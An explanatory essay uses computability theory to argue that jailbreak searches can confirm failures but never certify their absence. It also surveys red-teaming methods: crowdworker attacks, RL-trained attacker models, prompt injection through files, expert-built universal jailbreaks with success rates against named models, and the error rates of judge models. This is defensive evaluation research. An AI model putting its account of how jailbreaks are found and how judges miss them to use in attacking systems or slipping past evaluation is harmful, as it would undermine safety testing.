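# Why red-teaming can find a jailbreak but cannot certify that none exists

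## What the tester is asking, and the computability needed to answer

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes it as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or with automated tools, and then updating the model to avoid them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the system to produce something its developers meant it to withhold. Attackers often find one by rewording a request that the system has refused.

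A tester who finds a jailbreak can prove that it exists by showing the prompt and the output, but finding nothing proves much less. One reason is that there are more prompts than anyone can try. A second obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing time. It comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a program can answer. The theory dates from the 1930s, and a tester needs only a small part of it.

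Ganguli and colleagues searched by hand, hiring 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the second reply gave the worker another chance to catch a bad one. At the end, the worker scored the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The team collected 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, so the search mostly covered what those people thought of trying.

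The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each worker judge. This is reasonable for collecting bad outputs to train on, but nobody can check a claim about all prompts until somebody has fixed what counts as harm. The *system under test* is the model together with its filters, tools and decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word), which together form one program that takes in a prompt and returns an output. The *harm test* is the rule or procedure that marks each output as harmful or not. A *failing input* is a prompt on which the system under test produces an output that the harm test marks as harmful.

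### One prompt against all prompts

Write S(x) for the output that the system under test produces on prompt x, and let H(y) be 1 if the harm test marks output y as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The tester wants to know which of two statements is true:

- There is a prompt x with H(S(x)) = 1.
- For every prompt x, H(S(x)) = 0.

The second statement is an *absence claim*, a claim that no failing input exists in a stated set of prompts. Here the set contains every possible prompt.

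A single failing input proves that a jailbreak exists, and anyone with access to the system can rerun it to check. If the system makes random choices, the tester also has to record the seed, the string that fixes those choices. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) model a language model as a function of a prompt and a seed in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. No single run can prove that no jailbreak exists, because even after a million harmless outputs, an untried prompt could still produce a harmful one.

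Programmers know this asymmetry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra's example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would only ever perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testers could not convincingly demonstrate the circuit's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that their only hope was to look at how it was built.

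The word "never" is too strong as it stands. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if there are finitely many, and that even when there are infinitely many, tests establish the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. Dijkstra's tester lacked the time to try every input. An AI tester has the same problem if prompt length is capped, because the number of prompts is finite but too large to test them all. Without a cap, the number of prompts is infinite, which is a different kind of obstacle.

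### Listing every prompt

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, finite vocabulary. A prompt is a finite string of tokens. There are infinitely many prompts, but it is still possible to put them all in one list so that each has a definite place. The trick is to sort by length first and alphabetically second, the same order that Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, mention for listing all finite English phrases. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, a and b, the list (leaving out the empty prompt) begins

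a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa, aab, …

Plain dictionary order would not work. It would start a, aa, aaa, aaaa and never get to b.

It is easy to calculate a prompt's place. Number the k tokens of the vocabulary from 1 to k. Then the prompt with tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ stands at position

t₁·kⁿ⁻¹ + t₂·kⁿ⁻² + … + tₙ.

For "ba", with k = 2, this gives 2·2 + 1 = 5, and "ba" is fifth in the list above. The calculation can also be reversed to find the prompt at a given position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the one-token prompts fill the first 100,000 places and the two-token prompts fill the next ten billion. But every prompt has a finite position, so a program that works down the list will eventually reach it. Mathematicians call an infinite set with such a list *countable*.

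Programs are finite strings of symbols too, so the same method lists every program as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Because programs are strings, one program can take another as input, as a compiler or a virus scanner does.

### Decidable and computably enumerable sets

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. A program *halts* on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. For example, a program that counts down from its input to zero halts on every positive whole number, but a program whose only instruction is "do this instruction again" does not halt on any input.

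A set is *decidable* if some algorithm takes any candidate, always halts, and correctly answers whether the candidate is in the set. The set of prime numbers is decidable because a program can check whether any smaller number above 1 divides the candidate. The set of prompts that contain a particular phrase is also decidable, because a program can scan for the phrase. Post (1944) noted in *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems* that every finite set is decidable, because an algorithm can compare the candidate with each member in turn.

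Decidability is a property of a family of questions. Whether one particular system has a failing input is a single question with a fixed answer, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A proof of undecidability therefore rules out a method that works for every case in the family, but it does not make any particular case unprovable.

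A set is *computably enumerable* if some program lists all its members and nothing else. If the set is infinite, the listing never ends. An equivalent definition, closer to what a tester does, is that some algorithm halts on every member of the set and runs forever on everything else. Given the listing program, such an algorithm can run it and halt when the candidate appears. If the candidate isn't a member, the algorithm runs forever, and the person waiting never learns that it won't halt. Conversely, as notes from the Open Logic Project explain, a program can list the set by running through all possible computations of the algorithm and writing down each input on which it halts.

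Post's example was the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For x² − 2y² = 1, a program that tries whole numbers in increasing size soon reaches x = 3, y = 2 and stops. This search eventually finds a solution to any equation that has one, so the solvable equations are computably enumerable. For x² − 3y² = 2, the same program runs forever because there is no solution. A person can prove this in one line (a square never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3), but the search can't establish it. Post wrote in 1944 that the general problem of telling solvable equations from unsolvable ones "begs for an unsolvability proof". Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970, so although an algorithm can confirm any solvable equation, no algorithm can correctly rule out every unsolvable one.

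### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program p halts on a given input x. The proof that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case takes only a few lines, and Hamkins and Nenu give it in roughly this form.

Suppose somebody has a program D that takes any p and any x, always halts, and correctly answers whether p halts on x. Use D to build a new program q, which takes a program p as its input and does the following:

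1. It runs D on the pair (p, p), to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If D answers yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If D answers no, q halts at once.

Now suppose q runs on its own text. If D answers that q halts, then q loops forever. If D answers that q does not halt, then q halts. Either way D is wrong about the pair (q, q), so no such D can exist. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the pairs (p, p), which form the diagonal of a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top.

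For any halting checker that always answers, the argument gives a way to construct a program on which that checker is wrong. The checker may still be right about many other programs. Exact loops, for instance, are easy to detect, because a deterministic program that returns to an earlier complete state must repeat forever. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the hard cases are the programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as a search for a solution to x² − 3y² = 2 that tries larger and larger numbers.

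Many textbooks and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which is strictly speaking a mistake. Hamkins and Nenu found that the paper never uses the word "halt", and its machines run forever by design. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis, as Lucas (2021) also concluded in *The origins of the halting problem*. Turing proved a very similar result that is rather closer to the tester's question.

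The halting programs are nonetheless computably enumerable. As in the proof, each program needs to be considered only on its own text. An algorithm can list the ones that halt by working in rounds. In round n, it runs each of the first n programs for n steps and writes down any that have halted. If program 40 halts after a million steps, it gets onto the list in round one million. Running p₁ to the end, then p₂, then p₃ would not work, because the first program that never halts would block all those after it. With rounds, the list eventually includes every program that halts and no others.

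### Reductions

Knowing one undecidable problem makes it much easier to find others. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a mechanical way of turning each question of type A into a question of type B with the same answer. In symbols, it is a computable function f such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. Anyone who could solve B could then solve A by translating first, so, as Post put it, if A is unsolvable then B must be unsolvable too. To show that a new problem is undecidable, one has to translate the halting problem into the new problem. It is easy to get the direction wrong and translate the new problem into the halting problem, which does not show that the new problem is undecidable.

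In 1936, Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem and show that halting reduces to it. For any program and input, we can change the program so that it prints an otherwise unused symbol just before it halts, and leave the rest of its behavior the same. The new program prints that symbol exactly when the old one halts, so a method for predicting printing would also predict halting, which is impossible in general. Printing also reduces to halting, because we can make a program halt when it prints the symbol and loop forever if it would otherwise have stopped without printing it. The tester's question is similar, but it concerns a harmful output instead of a symbol, and every possible prompt instead of one input.

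### Why nobody can list the programs that never halt

A program can list everything that halts, but no program can list everything that doesn't. This follows from the undecidability of halting and a theorem in Post's 1944 paper, which states that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its *complement* (everything outside it) are computably enumerable.

The proof has two halves. If the set is decidable, a program can go through all the candidates in order, run the deciding algorithm on each, and add it to a list of members or a list of non-members according to the answer. This enumerates both sets. Conversely, suppose one program lists the members as n₁, n₂, n₃, … and another lists the non-members as m₁, m₂, m₃, …. To decide about a candidate, we run the two programs in alternation, producing n₁, m₁, n₂, m₂ and so on, and compare each item with the candidate. Every candidate is on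 one of the two lists, so it turns up after finitely many steps, and the list it turns up on gives the answer.

The programs that halt on their own text are computably enumerable, as the rounds showed, but not decidable, as the diagonal argument showed. If the programs that run forever on their own text were also computably enumerable, then by the theorem the halting programs would be decidable. So no program lists exactly the programs that run forever on their own text.

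Post also directly constructed a set that no program can list. He put all the listing programs in order and defined U as the set of numbers n that appear on the nth program's list. A number n is in the complement of U exactly when it is missing from the nth list, so the complement differs from every list by at least one number. Counting shows that such sets must exist, since there are only countably many programs and uncountably many sets of numbers, but Post identified a specific one.

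A program can list some of the non-halting programs. For example, it could list all those that fall into an exact loop. Proofs are also finite strings, so another program could go through every formal proof in a trustworthy system of axioms and list each program proved to run forever. But any such list that contains no mistakes must omit infinitely many non-halting programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding those by hand would produce the complete list that Post's theorem rules out.

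## Setting up a search that confirms every failure

Before searching, the tester has to say exactly what the search is for. Given a system S and a harm test H, the *failure set* is the set of all prompts on which the system fails:

F = {x : H(S(x)) = 1}.

A jailbreak exists exactly when F has at least one member. How well a program can recognize members of F depends on whether S always stops and on what H tests about the output.

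If S stops on every prompt and H is decidable, then F is decidable, because we can test whether x is in F by running S on x and applying H to the output. This works for a chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies, because it always stops. A system that can write code and run it without a time limit may not stop, because it can start a program that never finishes. The same procedure still answers "yes" on every member of F, but it may run forever on some prompts outside F. F is then computably enumerable but may not be decidable. For example, a system could treat its prompt as a program, run that program on its own text, and print a banned phrase if the program finishes. Its failure set would be the set of programs that halt on their own text, which no algorithm can decide.

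### What the harm test asks about the output

Amer and colleagues avoid this complication by considering only models that stop on every prompt and seed. Any remaining difficulty then comes from the harm test, and they compare several kinds of test.

The easiest kind of test looks for banned phrases. A finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text once from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, can do this in one step per symbol. It can also use a little context, for example by flagging a word unless a particular other word comes right after it. Checking whether brackets are correctly nested takes more memory, but that is decidable too. These tests are limited because a list of phrases is a poor definition of harm.

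Suppose the output is a program, and the harm test asks whether it will ever perform a harmful action, such as deleting the user's files. A tester can confirm that a program is harmful by running it in isolation until it tries to delete something. But Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The proof resembles the reduction from halting to printing. For any program e, we can write a program that simulates e on e's own text and deletes the files only if e finishes, so the new program is harmful exactly when e halts on its own text. The harmful programs are therefore computably enumerable but not decidable, and by Post's theorem no program can list exactly the harmless ones.

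This test becomes decidable if the tester asks only whether the program does any harm in its first million steps, because running it for a million steps gives the answer. It is also decidable if the system only writes programs whose running time the tester can calculate in advance from their text. Requiring a particular format or programming style isn't enough if programs in that format can still perform any computation.

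Text can also do harm through the person who reads it. Amer and colleagues consider an idealized reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Whether a message leads this reader to a harmful action is undecidable, for the same reason as with programs. Real people don't follow instructions this way, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

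The worst case in the paper is a harm test that forbids false statements. Consider only sentences about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication, "less than", and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program lists exactly the true ones. No program can list exactly the false ones either, because negating every sentence on that list would give a list of the true ones. So the set of forbidden outputs is not computably enumerable, and neither is its complement. (If the sentences may use addition but not multiplication, truth becomes decidable.)

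A search can expose some false claims. If a chatbot wrongly asserts that every number has some checkable property, a search through the numbers will eventually reach a counterexample. But if it wrongly asserts that infinitely many numbers have the property, the search may never expose the error, because it can pass the last number with the property without any sign that there are no more.

Under this harm test, a system that ignores its prompt and always prints the same sentence of arithmetic has a failing input exactly when that sentence is false. A method that confirmed every such failing system could be used to list exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do. So the tester can't even be sure of eventually confirming a failure that exists.

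In practice, testers use harm tests that always give an answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats a hazardous behavior as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help with that behavior. For most of the benchmark's hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Language models assign the scores. A procedure like this always stops, so the harm test is decidable, but its verdicts may be wrong.

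### When the system samples its output

So far S(x) has been a single output. When a model's output is random, the tester also needs to define when a prompt fails.

The obvious definition is that a prompt fails if it *could* produce a harmful output. For a standard language model this is useless. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

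P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The exponential function is never zero, so every token has some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in exact arithmetic every finite text is a possible reply to every prompt. If each token of a 200-token harmful text had a probability of one in a million, the whole text would have a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, which is still above zero. Even "hello" is therefore a jailbreak if the term covers every prompt that could produce a harmful reply.

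One way to repair the definition is to consider the *truncated sampling* that developers often use to generate text, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes every such method by its allowed set, the tokens that may come next after a given text. The method divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of the set. Top-k sampling allows the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. For example, when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out every other next token.

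Truncation makes some harmful texts impossible, so it becomes meaningful to ask whether a prompt could produce one. The answer depends on the decoding settings. *LLM Jailbreak Oracle* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in these settings can greatly change how vulnerable a model is, and it criticizes evaluations that use only *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding is easy to check because it gives one output per prompt, whereas top-k sampling with k = 10 allows up to 10²⁰ different replies of 20 tokens.

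The other repair is to set a threshold. Lin and colleagues ask whether any single harmful reply has a high enough probability compared with the average for typical replies of the same length. The tester chooses what fraction of that average is high enough. A fixed threshold would not work because any particular long reply, even an ordinary one, is very improbable.

A tester may care more about the total probability of harm than about any one reply. The tester can then say that a prompt x fails if p(x), the probability that the system's output on x is harmful, exceeds some threshold q. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the total probability of harmful continuations within a set number of tokens. It argues that a model can refuse in the one reply a tester sees and still give a non-negligible probability to harmful replies.

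A search can confirm that p(x) exceeds q, but in general it can't confirm that p(x) is at or below q. As an example, take a system that tosses a coin until it gets heads, and prints something harmful if this took an even number of tosses. The probability of harm is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

A program that adds up the probabilities of the harmful outcomes one by one gets 0.25, then 0.3125, then about 0.328. If q is 0.3, the total passes q at the second outcome, and the tester can stop with a proof. If q is exactly 1/3, the total keeps approaching q but never passes it, and the tester can't tell from any partial total that it never will.

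Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove the general version for programs that toss coins. They add up the results over all numbers of steps and all sequences of tosses. If the full sum is above q, some finite part of it is already above q, so "greater than q" is computably enumerable. "At or below q" is not, because a system could run some program e and print a harmful text if e halts. Its probability of harm would be 1 if e halts and 0 if it doesn't, so anyone who could always confirm a probability of at most 1/2 could also confirm that any non-halting program never halts, which is impossible.

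The situation is better for a chatbot that always stops. Amer and colleagues show that if a random procedure halts on every sequence of coin tosses, it has only finitely many possible runs, so a program can calculate the exact probability of each result. They apply this to a randomized guard, but the argument works equally well for a model. Exact softmax still causes a small problem because its probabilities usually have infinitely many digits, which a computer can only approximate. A few digits are enough to tell that a p(x) of 0.0101 is above a q of 0.01, but if the two are exactly equal, computing more digits will never confirm it.

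Even where the exact probability of a harmful output can be calculated in principle, there are far too many outputs to go through. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tries to prove a lower bound on that probability. Ordinary sampling from a well-trained model usually produces no harmful outputs, in which case the only proven lower bound is zero. The paper's method steers generation toward harmful outputs and obtains a higher bound that is still rigorous.

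In practice, the prompt and random seed also do not always determine the output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that a model can give different outputs even when the tester fixes the seed and removes the deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that companies usually process several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware does the arithmetic. For a hosted model, the "seed" would therefore have to include other customers' activity at the time.

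### Listing prompts, seeds and steps together

Assume now that the tester controls the seed and has a harm test that at least confirms every harmful output. It is possible to write a search that stops if and only if a failing input exists. (For simplicity, a prompt fails here if any seed gives a harmful output, so the threshold is zero.)

Start with the list of all prompts in order of length, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and a similar list of all seeds, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Going through every seed for x₁ before starting on x₂ would never get to x₂, because there are infinitely many seeds. So combine the two into a single list of pairs, ordered by the sum of their positions:

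(x₁, r₁), (x₁, r₂), (x₂, r₁), (x₁, r₃), (x₂, r₂), (x₃, r₁), …

The pair (xᵢ, rⱼ) is at position (i + j − 2)(i + j − 1)/2 + i, so every pair has a definite position.

The search then works in rounds, like the program that lists all halting programs. In round n, it does the following:

1. It takes the first n pairs on the list.
2. For each one, it runs the system for up to n steps. If the system finishes early, it spends the remaining steps on the harm test.
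3. If the harm test marks an output as harmful within those n steps, the search prints the prompt, the seed and the output, and stops. Otherwise it goes on to round n + 1.

Computer scientists call this interleaving *dovetailing*. To prove that it works, suppose a failing pair is at position m, and the system and harm test together need t steps on it. Round n takes at most n² steps, so every round finishes. Unless the search stops earlier on another failure, it reaches the round whose number is the larger of m and t. There it runs the failing pair long enough for the harm test to mark its output as harmful, and stops. Conversely, the search stops only when the harm test has marked an output as harmful, so if it stops, a failing input exists.

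In a toy case, the system has two tokens, a and b, and tosses one coin, so the only seeds are 0 and 1. With just two seeds, the pairs can go in order of prompt. The table gives the total number of steps that the system and harm test need.

| Position | Prompt | Seed | Steps needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 2 | harmless |
| 2 | a | 1 | 3 | harmless |
| 3 | b | 0 | never stops | none |
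| 4 | b | 1 | 7 | harmful |
| 5 | aa | 0 | 1 | harmless |
| 6 | aa | 1 | 4 | harmless |

In round 1, the search runs the pair (a, 0) for one step and gets no result. That pair finishes in round 2, and (a, 1) finishes in round 3. The search also starts (b, 0) in round 3, but that run never finishes. It starts (b, 1) in round 4 but runs it for only four steps. By round 6, both runs for aa have also finished. In round 7, (b, 1) gets its seventh step, the harm test marks the output as harmful, and the search stops.

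A search that finished each pair before starting the next would have got stuck on (b, 0) and never reached the failure at (b, 1). If we change the verdict on (b, 1) to harmless and no later pair fails, the dovetailed search runs forever. Somebody watching it in round 1,000 could not tell whether it would ever stop.

The same method works for a threshold q above zero. For each prompt, the search adds up the probabilities of the coin-toss sequences it has found that lead to a harmful output, and it stops when any prompt's total passes q. The method also works when the harm test can confirm harm but not rule it out, as with programs that delete files, because the step limit also applies to the harm test. It fails when the harmful outputs are false sentences of arithmetic, because the search has no test to run for them.

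### Guiding the search

Nobody would test a real system this way, because the list starts with a huge number of short, mostly meaningless prompts. Real testers start with prompts they expect to work.

Perez, Huang and colleagues introduced a way to automate this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier marks the offensive answers. They first asked for a list of questions to ask someone, with no further guidance, and collected half a million. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question writer for each offensive reply, and the failure rate rose to over 40%. But 78% of the questions from that version contained the word "invisible", so most of them tested the same weakness.

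OpenAI's successor learns from its target as it goes. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a changing group of defending models, mostly on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the AI system reads. The attacking model found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a public competition. In a separate experiment with another attacking model, the researchers compared independent attempts with a series in which the attacker could see how earlier attempts had gone. The series succeeded more often with the same number of queries.

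Human experience can make a similar difference. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreaks by combining known components, chosen either at random or by one experienced red-teamer. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's 500, a rate about 12 times as high. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 231 of the expert's 500, a rate about 26 times as high. Neither approach found any universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert mostly did better where random combinations already worked, so the gain was largely in speed.

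None of these searches is certain to find a failure that exists. Perez and colleagues wrote their questions with top-p sampling, which gave many prompts a probability of exactly zero, and they discarded any text without a question mark. If the only failing inputs were among the excluded prompts, their search would never have found one. Without truncation, if a fixed question writer gives a failing prompt some probability s above zero, the chance of not producing it in n independent attempts is (1 − s)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. But s may be too small for this to matter in practice, and training that keeps changing the question writer can reduce s further.

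A tester can get the guarantee back by alternating, so that the computer runs one step of the guided search, then one step of the dovetailed list, and so on. If the list alone would have found a failure after T steps, the combined search finds one within 2T steps, however bad the guidance is. If the guidance is good, the combined search takes at most about twice as long as the guided search alone. The tester could also give the list only 1% of the steps, which changes the limit from 2T to 100T. A guided prompt that makes the system run forever can't block the list, because the two searches take turns.

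The list adds almost nothing to the chance of finding a jailbreak this year, because reaching prompts of realistic length would take far too long. But it makes the mathematical statement true without any assumption about how good the guided search is.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The proof that the search stops if and only if a failing input exists assumes that the harm test is always correct. In practice, the test is usually another AI model, which researchers call a judge, and judges make mistakes. A judge may stop the search by flagging a harmless output, or let it continue past a real failure.

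False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 outputs. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the outputs that were not jailbreaks, and it missed 23.6% of those that were. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is truly harmful. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged output is harmful is

(0.764 × 0.001) / (0.764 × 0.001 + 0.023 × 0.999) ≈ 0.032.

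If 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, the judge flags about 76 of them, along with about 2,298 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 31 is therefore correct, even though the judge is right about nearly 98% of harmless outputs. If one output in 10 were harmful, about 79% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

Applying error rates from one set of outputs to another like this is risky. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 examples so that the judge had flagged half of them. If the judge flags a much smaller share in an ordinary search, their sample probably overstates its false alarms and understates its misses. The total number of flags can reveal a mismatch. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 40% of the safe outputs in a labeled sample. At that rate, it would flag about 40% of a large set of outputs even if all of them were safe. If it flags only 20% of the outputs in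 a real search, its false-alarm rate there is probably much lower. False alarms also occur on benchmarks, where Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

A person can catch false alarms by checking each flagged output and continuing the search if they disagree with the flag. People don't always agree with each other either, but they can come fairly close. In the study by Maple and colleagues, nine reviewers reached an agreement score of 0.88 on whether responses were unsafe, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of different judge models gave the same verdict on 77.7% to 89.6% of outputs. Even the same judge, run twice, gave the same verdict only 92.9% of the time. A tester who uses a judge with random output needs to record the judge's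 seed as well as the system's.

A reviewer who checks only the flagged outputs never sees the failures that the judge misses. With this human check, the search stops if and only if the judge flags some failing input, which is a weaker guarantee than before. How much weaker depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent. If it misses each failure with probability 0.236, independently of the others, the chance that it misses five in a row is less than one in 1,000, so the search would soon find a failure in a system with many failing inputs.

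But some judges miss a whole type of failure every time. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small judge models that give the same answer on every run. They tended to label replies that complied with a harmful request as evasive, which made the measured rate of successful jailbreaks more than twenty times too low. On one collection of replies they found no compliance, while larger judges and human annotators found plenty. Neither repeating the test nor searching longer can correct this, because the judge would make the same mistake on each new example. Such a judge can still agree with a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of replies, so good overall agreement doesn't rule the problem out.

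Larger or better-known judges can still have this problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The trained classifier is the better choice for a search that has to confirm every failure, because a person can throw out its false alarms. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which a classifier flags an output, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. If that score is set low enough, the classifier flags everything and a person has to judge every output.

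## Why no search can confirm every true absence claim

The dovetailed search never gives an answer for a system that has no failing input. No method can report "no failing input" for exactly the systems that have none, even if it reads a system's code as well as running it. The proof uses little more than the halting problem.

### A system that fails only if a program halts

Take any program P that needs no input. (A program that runs e on e's own text is of this kind, so halting is undecidable for these programs too.) From P, build a system Sₚ that does the following with a prompt of n tokens:

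1. It runs P for n steps.
2. If P has halted by then, it prints one fixed harmful text.
3. If P has not halted, it prints a refusal.

The system uses only the prompt's length. It could run one step of P as it reads each token, so every run is short and eventually stops. The system is deterministic, and the harm test makes no mistakes because it only has to recognize one text.

If P halts at step t, then Sₚ refuses every prompt of fewer than t tokens and fails on all the others. If P never halts, Sₚ refuses every prompt. So Sₚ has a failing input exactly when P halts.

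Suppose a method M confirms every true absence claim and no false one. (Without the second condition, a program that confirms everything would qualify.) M takes the text of a system and halts with "confirmed" exactly when the system has no failing input. We could then go through all programs P in rounds, running M on each Sₚ and adding P to a list whenever M confirms Sₚ. The list would contain every program that never halts and no others. By Post's theorem, no program can produce that list, so M can't exist. This applies to anything that runs on a computer, including an AI model that reasons about the code.

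Although the proof starts from the halting problem, Sₚ always finishes, and a tester can find out whether any particular prompt is a failing input by running the system once. But there are infinitely many prompts, and no finite number of refusals rules out a failure on a longer prompt, so a guarantee that every run stops does not help without a cap on prompt length.

Nobody would sell a chatbot like Sₚ, so a method could be useful without handling it. The proof covers any family of systems that includes an Sₚ for every P, but it may not apply to a method meant only for a narrower family. Whether real language models form such a family depends on details of how they compute.

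### No rule for when to stop

A tester might settle for a rule that gives the length at which to stop searching. The rule would take the text of a system, always halt, and return a number N such that if the system has any failing input, it has one that is at most N tokens long. The tester could then determine whether a failing input exists by checking the finitely many prompts of up to N tokens.

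Such a rule would also solve the halting problem. Given P, we could apply the rule to Sₚ to get N and then run P for N steps. If P hasn't halted by then, Sₚ refuses every prompt of up to N tokens, so by the guarantee it has no failing input, and P never halts. So no computable rule can give a correct N for every system, even if N is allowed to be much larger than necessary.

For any proposed rule, we can also construct a system that defeats it. A standard construction due to Stephen Kleene lets a program obtain a copy of its own text. The system applies the rule to its own text to get N, then refuses any prompt of at most N tokens and prints the harmful text for any longer prompt. The system always stops, because the rule does. A tester who follows the rule sees only refusals and declares the system safe, but every prompt of N + 1 tokens is a jailbreak.

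### The five-state busy beaver

Even very small programs can take a very long time to halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into a game about Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads one cell, and a table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros, not counting machines that never halt. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

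Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, right, go to B | write 1, left, go to C |
| B | write 1, right, go to C | write 1, right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, right, go to D | write 0, left, go to E |
| D | write 1, left, go to A | write 1, left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, left, go to A |

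The machine starts in state A and can halt only by reading a 0 in state E. It first reaches E after six steps, but it reads a 1 there and continues. It halts at step 47,176,870, counting the halting step.

The system built from this machine refuses every prompt of up to 47,176,869 tokens and prints the harmful text on every longer one. A prompt of that length would fill several hundred novels. Even with a vocabulary of only two tokens, the number of prompts it refuses has more than 14 million digits. A tester who could read the code would do much better, because a computer can easily run the machine through all its 47 million steps.

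For decades nobody knew whether some other five-state machine ran longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that none does, so BB(5) = 47,176,870. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables, but many describe the same machine with its states renamed or differ only in entries that the machine never uses. That left 181,385,789 machines, and the team had to establish whether each one halts. They wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step. Volunteers finished translating it for a second proof checker, Lean, in July 2026, with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter on this research.

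This proof gives testers a stopping rule for systems built from five-state machines. If such a system refuses a prompt of 47,176,870 tokens, it has no failing input. In principle, one long enough prompt would suffice for any number of states n, since BB(n) is always finite. But no program can calculate BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n.

For six states, the known lower bound is already far beyond anything physical. Write 10↑↑k for a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the record, which a contributor called mxdys set in June 2025 and which still stood in November 2026:

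BB(6) > 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)).

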